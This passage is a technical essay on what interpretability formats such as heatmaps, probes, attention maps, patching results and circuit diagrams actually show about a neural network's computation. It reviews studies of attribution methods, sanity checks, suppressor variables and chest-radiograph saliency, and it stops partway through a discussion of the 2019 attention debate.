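# The causal claims implied by heatmaps, probes, feature labels, circuit diagrams and other explanations of neural networks

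## What an explanation of a neural network claims

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, that are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Interpretability is the study of how such networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers present their findings as heatmaps over the input, scores for how well a second classifier can predict some property from the network's internal numbers, labels for internal units, diagrams of parts and arrows, or sentences in plain English. Each of these formats suggests something about how the network computes. An arrow suggests that one part affects another, and a one-word label suggests that a unit has only one function. Such a suggestion is a structural claim, and it may be false even when the researchers measured what they intended to measure.

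Neural networks are unusual objects of scientific study because nothing about them is hidden. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already have every causal fact at the lowest level, because each output follows from known weights by known arithmetic. But nobody can understand why a network produced an output by following billions of multiplications. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare the interpretability researcher to a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will but still has to work out what the whole system is doing.

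An explanation therefore has to leave out almost everything, and whether what remains is still true of the network can be judged by two standards. An explanation is behaviourally faithful to the extent that it gives the same outputs as the network when run in its place. It is mechanistically faithful if it reaches those outputs by the same steps. For example, two programs can both sort a list correctly, one by swapping neighbours and the other by splitting the list and merging the halves. Each would be a behaviourally faithful explanation of the other, but not a mechanistically faithful one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the stricter standard "explanatory faithfulness" and define it as a close match, layer by layer, between the intermediate values in the explanation and those in the network, over some stated distribution of inputs.

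### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and carries one vector per token position through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers pass information to each other by reading from it and adding to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arithmetic in full.

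A layer has two blocks, an attention block and then an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron", also known as a feedforward block). Some rescaling steps aside, a layer does this to the residual stream x:

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, the only parts that move information from one token position to another. For the token at position i, a head gives every position j up to and including i a weight a_ij, and the weights add up to one. The head then multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix W_OV and adds the weighted sum, Σ_j a_ij x_j W_OV, to the stream at position i. The weights determine which positions the head takes information from, while W_OV separately determines what information it takes and in what form it passes it on.

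The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The outputs of the non-linear function are the neurons. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the neuron's value. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues, so the neurons' separate results have to share a smaller number of dimensions.

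After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Because every block only adds to the stream, the logit for "Paris" is the sum of contributions from each head, each MLP block and the original token vector. These contributions are closer to a breakdown of the total than to a list of causes. If an experimenter removes a head, its term disappears, and every later part that used its output gets a different input, so the terms from those parts change too.

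The weights stay the same for every input, while the activations change. Activations are all the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, including neuron values, head outputs and the residual stream. Most interpretability methods work on activations.

### Observing and intervening

Researchers can study activations by observation, which means running the network on many inputs, recording the activations and looking for patterns. They can also intervene by changing something inside the network. In the formal definition that Geiger and colleagues use, an intervention sets a variable to a constant instead of computing it by its usual rule, and leaves every other rule unchanged. The network then recomputes everything downstream, and the experimenter sees what has changed in the output.

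Ablation is an intervention that removes a part's contribution. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example of a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In the first layer, an attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In the next layer, a neuron responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". No other part of the network contributes to the prediction. Ablating the head by setting its output to zero prevents the information about "Nobel" from reaching the neuron, so the prediction fails.

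Experimenters can replace a part's value with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on some other input. The choice matters because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and random noise can push activations away from those the network normally produces. The output may then break because the replacement value is unusual, which would tell us little about what the part usually does.

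Patching is more selective. It copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. To find where a model looks up a landmark's location, the experimenter runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one MLP block's output with the saved one. If this makes "Paris" more likely and "Rome" less likely, that block's output carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The experimenter repeats this for each block. Both prompts have the same grammar and language, and both ask for a place, so the patch does not disturb the processing of those features. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt in place of the Louvre one would show where the model keeps track of the language. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a positive result concerns only the difference between the two prompts.

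The direction of copying also determines what patching tests. Moving a Louvre activation into the Colosseum run tests whether the original activation was necessary to keep the answer "Rome". Moving a Colosseum activation into the Louvre run tests whether it is sufficient to produce "Rome". Neither result implies the other. Patching has its own version of the strange-number problem because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a value from one run may be incompatible with the context of the other.

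### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, often pictured as a ladder: what occurs together, what changes under intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to interpretability, with the rule that evidence from one level does not support a claim at the next. A network that rates film reviews as positive or negative illustrates why.

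At the first level, a researcher records the activations in layer 12 for a few thousand reviews and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict each review's sentiment from them. In the example Joshi and colleagues use, the probe is right on 92 percent of reviews it has not seen. The researcher can conclude that sentiment is decodable from layer 12, meaning that an outside classifier can recover it. The result does not show that the network uses this information. The probe may have found a direction that no later layer uses, or a correlate of sentiment, such as mentions of the director's name if reviewers name the director only when angry.

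For the second level, the researcher has to change something, for example by overwriting the activations along the probe's direction on several hundred reviews and measuring how the ratings change. In Pearl's notation, she compares p(y | do(h := h′)), the distribution of ratings y when she sets the activation h to h′, with the distribution when she leaves it alone. If the two differ, the activation affects ratings, on reviews like these and under this kind of change. This is a causal finding, but it doesn't show that the activation is the network's sentiment mechanism, because other routes through the network may have the same effect. It also doesn't show what happens with restaurant reviews or sarcasm. If the change raises the ratings of half the reviews and lowers the rest by the same amount, the average effect is zero even though the activation affects every rating.

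The third level concerns what would have happened in a single case, such as whether a network that rated a review negative would have rated it positive if one activation had been different. Pearl's method for answering such a question is to infer from what happened all the background factors that produced the result, make the change, and then work out the new result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the middle step, so most claims in interpretability that are worded as counterfactuals are really second-level claims.

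I think this is right for some claims and too strict for others. — 

Unlike a patient or an economy, a neural network has no hidden background conditions. An experimenter can rerun it on the same review with every weight and every earlier activation unchanged, alter only the numbers in question, and see how the rating changes. This comes very close to showing what the rating would have been if those exact numbers had been different. A claim about sentiment is harder to test, because "had the network not registered the review as negative" doesn't specify which numbers to change or what to replace them with. Zero, an average, and a value from a glowing review may give three different ratings.

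### When the evidence fixes the answer

Even at the right level, two different explanations can fit everything the experimenter has seen. An explanation is identifiable when it fits the available evidence better than any other.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case that can be illustrated with two simple networks. Each has three parts, A, B and C, where B copies A and C is the output. In the first network, C = 2B, so A affects the output only through B. In the second, C = A + B, so A also affects the output directly. Both networks output twice A on every input, so observation alone can't distinguish them. Changing A can't either, because C is still twice A in both. Changing B alters the output in both, so an experimenter who records only whether the output changed still can't tell the networks apart.

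Two finer experiments distinguish the two networks. One is to set B to 0 while A is 1, which gives an output of 0 in the first network and 1 in the second. The other, called path patching, is to change A only along its direct connection to C while B keeps its old value. This changes the output only in the second network, because the first has no such connection.

Whether something is identifiable thus depends on which experiments are available. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

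Experiments on a model's behaviour cannot settle some claims about its internals. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's outputs. After the rotation, the seventh coordinate holds a blend of what many coordinates held before. The model's behaviour alone therefore cannot support a claim that "coordinate 7 stands for sentiment". The case for neurons is stronger because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately, so rotating them would change the outputs. This is a reason to try neurons as the units of an explanation, though it does not show that any particular neuron stands for one thing.

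### Five questions to put to a format

Five questions help identify what an explanation format claims: what the parts are, how they combine, what influences what, which inputs the account holds for, and whether it is the only account. This is not a standard list, but most of it has a source in the philosophy of science. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) discusses neurobiology and molecular biology, where explaining something usually means describing a mechanism. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from some starting condition to some end. Entities are the parts, organisation is how they combine, activities are the influences that arrows in a diagram stand for, and the starting conditions limit where the account applies. The fifth question comes from the concept of identifiability.

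A diagram of the Nobel example might have a box for the head, a box for the neuron, an arrow between them, and arrows coming in from the two words. Whoever draws it this way has already assumed that the head and the neuron are the right parts. Another researcher could divide the same network into whole layers, or into directions in the residual stream, and draw a quite different diagram of the same run.

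Two arrows meet at the neuron, one from the head and one from "Peace", but the drawing doesn't show whether the neuron needs both inputs or would respond to either. In the example it needs both, so corrupting the head or either word breaks the prediction, but restoring just one of them in a corrupted run does not bring "Prize" back. If either input were enough, restoring one would bring the prediction back, and corrupting one would have no effect because the other would still activate the neuron. An experimenter who only corrupts parts or only restores them can therefore miss some that matter.

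Machamer and colleagues insist that each arrow should stand for a specific activity, and that an explanation has a gap wherever nobody can name one. The philosopher James Woodward's 2003 account provides a test for whether an arrow belongs in the diagram at all. It is one of the manipulability theories, which treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* (2001). In Geiger and colleagues' formal version, Y is a direct cause of X if there is some setting of all the other variables at which changing Y alone changes X. Because one such setting is enough, a real network has an enormous number of arrows by this test, most of them representing weak effects. A diagram with six arrows therefore implies that the omitted ones hardly matter.

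The components in a circuit diagram may matter a good deal on some inputs and hardly at all on others. Machamer and colleagues distinguish how abstract a description is from how widely it holds. The scheme in which DNA makes RNA and RNA makes protein covers most protein synthesis in most species. The scheme for certain viruses, in which RNA makes protein directly, is just as abstract and looks just as general on the page, but it covers far fewer cases. Similarly, patching results hold only for the kinds of prompt used in the experiment, and the boxes and arrows of a circuit diagram cannot show which kinds those were.

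Researchers who find a set of parts sufficient for a task have not shown that it is the only such set. Heimersheim and Nanda note that they and others usually don't claim to have found even the smallest one. But a single diagram gives the impression that no other circuit exists, and a phrase such as "the circuit for" some task strengthens that impression. Joshi and colleagues, who surveyed how papers word their claims, treat the step from "a circuit" to "the circuit" as a separate inference that needs its own evidence.

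The table applies the five questions to the main formats and uses a few more terms. A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that researchers treat as representing one thing. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. A transcoder is a related network that predicts a layer's output from its input using a few active features. A replacement model is a copy of the original network with transcoders in place of some layers.

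| Format | What it shows | What it invites the reader to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap over the input | A score for each word or pixel, usually how sensitive the output is to it | The network based its answer on the bright regions, each adding its own share |
| Attention map | The weights a head gives to each token position | The network used the tokens with high weights, and used them for their meaning |
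| Causal tracing map | How far restoring an activation at each layer and position brings back the original answer | The network stores the relevant fact at the bright spot |
| Probe score | How accurately a separate classifier reads a property from activations | The network represents the property and computes with it |
| Steering direction | How outputs change when an experimenter adds a vector to the activations | The vector is the network's own variable for that concept |
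| Feature label | A short phrase that fits the inputs on which a feature is active | The feature stands for that one concept, wherever it is active |
| Circuit diagram | Parts and connections whose ablation or patching changes performance on a task | These parts, wired this way, are how the network does the task |
| Attribution graph | Influences between features in a replacement model, usually on one prompt | The original network went through these steps in this order |
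| Algorithm matched to a network | A short program whose variables line up with activations under a set of interventions | The network runs this program and no other |
| Explanation in a sentence | A reason in ordinary language, from a researcher or a language model | The stated reason produced the output, and would do so again in similar cases |

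## Heatmaps over the input

A heatmap colours each pixel of an image, or each word of a text, according to a score for how much it mattered to the network's output. Researchers call these scores attributions, and they usually call an image heatmap a saliency map. Dozens of methods produce them, but most of the debate concerns gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

Gradient saliency is the simplest. Let f(x) be the output of interest, such as the logit for "dog", and x_i the i-th number in the input. The score is a derivative:

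s_i = ∂f/∂x_i

The gradient at x_i is how fast the output changes when x_i changes slightly and all other inputs stay the same. (A word enters the network as a vector, so for text the researcher combines the scores of all the numbers in that vector.) The gradient describes the effect of an intervention, but only a very small one. If the network already gives "dog" a probability near 1, the output may have levelled off, and the gradient can be near zero even at pixels the network needs to classify the image.

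Integrated Gradients gets around this by starting from a baseline b, an input that is supposed to contain nothing, such as a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the derivatives along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input x. A cruder related method, gradient × input, multiplies each input value by the derivative taken only at x.

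Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Suppose every feature starts out absent, and the experimenter switches features on one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of feature i is the change in output when i is switched on, averaged over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over all subsets of the other n − 1 features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, programs such as SHAP estimate the sum from samples.

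A network has to receive a number for every input feature, so features treated as "absent" still need values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three ways to choose them: use a fixed baseline, draw values from other inputs without regard to the features that are present, or draw values that are likely given those features. The last two give different Shapley values unless the features are statistically independent.

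### Scores that add up

The scores from Integrated Gradients and Shapley values add up exactly to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the network's output on the input x and its output on the baseline b. This can lead readers to think that each bright region of a heatmap contributed its own amount to the output, and that removing the region would lower the output by that amount. This is true of a network that sums separate contributions from its inputs, but it can be badly wrong for one that combines them in any other way.

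Two very small networks show the problem. Each has two inputs that can be 0 or 1. The AND network outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the OR network outputs 1 if at least one is. The task is to explain the output at (1,1) against a baseline of (0,0).

Two inputs can be switched on in only two orders. In the AND network, switching on an input raises the output from 0 to 1 only if it comes second. In the OR network, it does so only if it comes first. Each input's average effect over the two orders is therefore one half in both networks.

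| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| Output with only one input on | 0 | 1 |
| Output at (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each input | ½ | ½ |
| Output after removing one input from (1,1) | 0 | 1 |

The AND and OR networks have identical heatmaps, but removing one input flips the AND network's answer and leaves the OR network's unchanged. If the scores were separate contributions, removing one input would reduce the output to one half, which happens in neither network.

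Integrated Gradients also assigns one half to each input for both AND and OR. Written as smooth functions, AND is x₁x₂ and OR is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. At the point (α, α) on the line from (0,0) to (1,1), the derivative with respect to x₁ is α for AND and 1 − α for OR, and both integrate to one half. The plain gradient at (1,1) distinguishes the networks, since it is 1 for each input of AND and 0 for each input of OR. But a blank map for OR would suggest that neither input mattered, when the output depends on at least one of them being 1.

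### The impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if an input changed, for example whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's predicted chance of repaying. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of attribution methods cannot guarantee better predictions than guessing. They mention a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

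The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between f(x) and the average output over the baseline, which may be a single input or a distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the entire model.

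Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution alone whether the output rises or falls as feature j increases near x. Specificity is the chance that she answers "rises" when it does rise, and sensitivity is the chance that she answers "falls" when it falls. Each is measured on the model for which her rule works worst. For every complete and linear method, and every rule for reading its scores,

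specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the heatmap can reach this limit by tossing a coin, which scores one half on both, or by always answering "falls", which scores 0 and 1. In this sense, the heatmap is no better than random guessing.

With a single feature and a single baseline input b, completeness forces the score to be f(x) − f(b), which depends on the output at only two points. Suppose one model's output rises from 0 at the baseline to 0.6 at x and is still rising there. Another model's output also starts at 0, but rises to 0.7 before x and is falling when it reaches 0.6 at x. The feature scores 0.6 in both models, so no rule for reading the score can distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair exists for any two local behaviours a user might want to distinguish, as long as the class of models is flexible enough to vary outside the neighbourhood of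 x, as ordinary neural networks are, and the baseline also extends outside that neighbourhood. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because when a model depends on only one of them, that feature must get the same score as in the one-feature case.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's conditions, and because they do, they cannot answer questions about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different result.

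The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, so it doesn't show how the methods perform on networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. In nearly every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance, both at predicting whether a feature should go up or down and at finding features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did on images. The theorem doesn't cover gradients, which are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients succeed for questions about small enough changes. Most methods give the right answer for a linear model.

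### Random weights and edge detectors

The best-known test of heatmaps needs no theory. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that a map meant to explain what a network has learned should change if the learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. The fully randomised network serves as a null model because it is known to have learned nothing.

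Gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which combines the channels of a late layer, weighted by their gradients, into a coarse map. Guided Backpropagation failed the test. It computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives crisp pictures, and these stayed the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from the two methods, also failed. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't use the network at all.

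After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a network's layers, a bird was still recognisable in the Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps. The signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately, however, so pixels that had counted for the bird now often counted against it. They also trained a network on shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95 percent of the training images and could only guess on new ones, yet these methods' maps of handwritten digits still showed the digit. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, trace the persistence of these shapes to multiplying by the input. The background of a digit image is zero, so its scores are zero whatever the weights, and the outline of the digit remains even when the weights are random. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found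 that conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text.

Later work showed that a method can fail the test even when its heatmaps depend on the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that most test images contain only the object to be recognised, so a method may highlight that object for both a trained and an untrained network. They built pairs of pictures, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these pairs, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained one.

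Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, also found that a map of random noise passes the test with a nearly perfect score, because it never resembles the previous map. A faithful map can score worse because randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, for example, the map should leave the grass dark before and after. When Binder and colleagues instead covered up parts of the image in the order they were ranked by each map, Guided Backpropagation did better than both the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

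Researchers still run the test but expect less from it. Zimmermann and Loho (2026) cite these criticisms in *Hidden Monotonicity* and call the test a "complementary diagnostic tool". When they randomised the last three layers of an image classifier, the maps from SplitLRP, one of the methods they tested, hardly changed (the rank correlation between the maps before and after was about 1.00). Given Binder and colleagues' argument about lower layers, this result is a reason to look more closely at SplitLRP but not enough to discard it. Passing the test shows only that the map depends in some way on the weights, and readers infer much more than that from a heatmap.

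### Suppressor variables

Even a score that depends on the weights in exactly the right way can mislead. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example with two variables. A model has to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. X₂ has nothing to do with Y, but it contaminates the measurement of X₁:

X₁ = Y − X₂

The best model is f = X₁ + X₂, which cancels the contamination and recovers Y perfectly. Its gradient is 1 for both inputs. If Y is 3 and X₂ is 2, then X₁ is 1. With a baseline of zero, both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give X₁ a score of 1 and X₂ a score of 2, so X₂ gets twice as much credit as X₁ even though only X₁ carries information about Y.

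Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor because the model uses it to suppress noise in another variable. A more realistic case is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model corrects for age, and an attribution method may then report age as important.

A defender of heatmaps can reply that the model does use X₂. If an experimenter holds X₁ at 1 and raises X₂ from 2 to 5, the output goes from 3 to 6. The heatmap is right about this effect but wrong about what would happen in the world, where raising X₂ would lower X₁ by the same amount and the output would stay at 3. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods are meant to find the features a model uses. They object that people want the scores for purposes that require more than this. For example, a hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be discriminating,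 or it may be removing the influence of sex from some other measurement. An auditor would want to treat these cases very differently but couldn't tell them apart from the score alone.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that a suppressor can also get a score with a misleading sign. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose follows the rule

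G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise. A large breakfast gives an innocent explanation for high glucose, so for a given reading it makes diabetes less likely. The Shapley values accordingly show carbohydrates counting against diabetes, and a careless reader might conclude that a big breakfast protects against the disease. Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that treats the other features as set by intervention instead of merely observed. It gives breakfast no importance, as it should. But computing it requires knowing what causes what in the data, which neither the model nor the data alone can supply.

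### Watermarks and chest radiographs

One success of heatmaps was exposing a classifier that had learned to recognise horses partly from a photographer's watermark. In 2019 researchers noticed that the watermark was highlighted in maps made by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. The natural conclusion was that the map highlighted the watermark because the network had learned to rely on it.

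Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested that conclusion with controls. They trained classifiers on three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog pictures. In the confounded version, 80 percent of dogs and 20 percent of cats had a translucent watermark, which helped to tell them apart. In the balanced version, half of each had the watermark, so it gave no information about the animal. The third version had no watermarks. The networks trained on confounded pictures learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat) was 0.92 on confounded test images and 0.79 on balanced ones.

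The maps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues measured how much importance five attribution methods gave to the watermarked area, relative to the average for the image. This ratio was about 2 when a test image had the watermark and about 1 when it didn't, whichever version of the data the network had trained on. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, compared with 2 to 3 percent for whether the training data were confounded or balanced. The watermark was given the most importance in networks trained without watermarks.

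They then reversed the colour code so that dark pixels had the large numbers. The pictures stayed the same and the networks classified them about as well, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. The same happened with Integrated Gradients in two of the three training conditions. This is unsurprising because its formula includes the factor (x_i − b_i), which gives a pixel far from the baseline value a larger score for the same gradient. In a second experiment, on 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter images, again largely regardless of what the network had learned.

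Two details make the result somewhat less damning. Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score, which discards the signs that distinguished trained from random networks in Adebayo and colleagues' test. The watermark also probably did affect the networks trained without watermarks, because their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on the balanced images. A bright watermark in their heatmaps may therefore accurately reflect the networks' sensitivity to it. But it still doesn't help someone find out whether a network has learned a shortcut, which the horse example seemed to show was possible with a heatmap.

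In hospitals, a heatmap next to a diagnosis is supposed to help a doctor notice when the model has relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether the maps contain enough information for this. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then evaluated 303,768 decisions per model at the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 percent of the findings the models flagged were false alarms, so the test included many errors.

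The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5 percent of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1 percent with the transformer. When other radiologists were asked to mark the most representative point, their mark fell inside the outline for 88.8 percent. Chapagai and colleagues measured how plausible a whole map looked by dividing the share of attribution inside the chest by the chest's share of the image. Attribution spread evenly over the image gives a value of 1.

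This plausibility score was almost useless for telling correct flags from false ones. At the NIH, the chance that a correct flag had a higher score than a false one was 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer; guessing would give 0.5. When flags were scored by the model's confidence, measured as the distance from its decision threshold, the chances were 0.646 and 0.660. Adding plausibility to an error detector based on confidence improved it by at most 0.011 at any site.

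For the convolutional network, adding it sometimes reduced performance. At the NIH, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence, while in Hanoi they were associated with correct decisions. A detector tuned at the NIH therefore adjusted in the wrong direction in Hanoi, and its performance fell by 0.023. The different mix of diseases at each hospital probably explains part of the reversal.

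Both models' maps passed the weight-randomisation test, with correlations near zero between the maps before and after the output layer was randomised. The maps therefore depended on what the models had learned, but they didn't show when the models were wrong. For the convolutional network, this is unsurprising because its map, before negative values are removed, adds up to the class score apart from a constant. The map shows how the evidence for the decision is spread over the image, so it can't serve as an independent check on that decision. If the network confidently reports a lung problem that isn't there, it has found strong evidence in the lungs, and the map highlights them.

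The study has limits. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some of the apparent errors in that dataset may be real findings. Chapagai and colleagues used one summary of each map, and other features may be more informative. They also did not test how doctors respond to heatmaps.

### Checks for additive attributions

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier responds to ten watermark pixels is to vary those pixels many times, without using a heatmap, and record whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, when the pixels vary by 5 percent, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a change of more than 1 percent in the output, with no false alarms and over 90 percent of real dependencies found. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method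 is practical for testing a specific suspicion but not for an open-ended search.

Deletion and insertion tests check a heatmap's ranking of the features. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes features from the input, starting with the highest score, and measures how quickly the output falls. In an insertion test, she starts from the baseline, adds the features in the same order, and measures how quickly the output rises. Both tests are worth running, as with corrupting and restoring parts inside a network. Deleting one input from (1,1) lowers the output only for AND, and inserting one into (0,0) raises it only for OR, so together the tests distinguish the two functions, which the Shapley values did not.

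As with ablation, the output may fall only because the altered image is unusual. One remedy is remove-and-retrain, which *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applies to its own maps. The experimenter deletes the top-scoring pixels from all the training images and trains a new classifier on what is left. If accuracy drops sharply, the deleted pixels carried information the task needs. But this result describes the data and the new network, and the original network may have relied on something else. Both kinds of test also fail on suppressors, as Haufe and colleagues point out, because removing X₂ from their example makes predictions worse even though X₂ carries no information about Y.

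They recommend testing methods on artificial data in which the experimenter chooses which features carry information. Clark and colleagues' watermark pictures are an example, and they revealed a failure that a single striking map had concealed. Such data can expose a bad method, but a method that succeeds on them may still fail on real images.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that publish attributions, to make authors state the choices behind their scores, including the baseline, the path from it to the input, and what counts as an absent feature. These choices can determine the result regardless of what the network computes. Integrated Gradients, for example, multiplies each pixel's score by x_i − b_i, the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, this difference is zero at every black pixel, so a black cat's fur gets zero attribution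 however much the network depends on it.

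## Attention maps and causal tracing maps

Attention maps and causal tracing maps are heatmaps of a network's interior, and readers usually infer more from them than the maps measure. They take an attention map to mean that information flows from the bright tokens to the current one, and the brightest spot on a causal tracing map to be where the network stores a fact. Causal tracing provides stronger causal evidence than attention maps because it intervenes on the network, while attention maps come from observation alone.

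### What an attention weight leaves out

An attention head adds the sum Σ_j a_ij x_j W_OV to the residual stream, but an attention map shows only the weights a_ij. It omits x_j W_OV, the vector that each weight multiplies. Suppose a head gives "the" a weight of 0.8 and "Paris" a weight of 0.2. If the vector from "the" has length 0.1 and the vector from "Paris" has length 2, their contributions have lengths 0.08 and 0.4, so "Paris" contributes five times as much even though it looks dimmer on the map. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes mapping the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight. This accounts for the vector's size, but doesn't show what the vector contains or whether any later layer uses it.

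After the first layer, a position no longer holds information only about its own token. Suppose a model with two layers and one head per layer processes three tokens. In the first layer, position 2 gives a weight of 0.8 to position 1 and 0.2 to itself, while positions 1 and 3 attend only to themselves. In the second layer, position 3 gives 0.9 to position 2, 0.1 to itself and nothing to position 1. The second layer's attention map shows no link between positions 3 and 1, but much of what position 3 receives from position 2 may have come from position 1.

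Attention rollout tries to account for this. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, add extra weights for the residual stream, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) sets out, each layer's matrix of attention weights A becomes

Â = ½A + ½I

where I is the identity matrix, and multiplying the Â matrices of successive layers adds up all the paths between two tokens. In the example, this gives position 3 a share of 0.18 from position 1, 0.27 from position 2 and 0.55 from itself.

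The formula weights attention and the residual stream by one half each. These weights are a guess, and *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls it unjustified to assume that the two contribute equally. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses the method but states that "influence" in its results means only what the rollout matrix encodes. The matrix leaves out W_OV, the rescaling steps and the MLP blocks, so it can't describe how the network's vectors change.

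### The 2019 dispute

The best-known argument about attention maps concerned simpler networks than transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied bidirectional LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the output depends on that average. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs.

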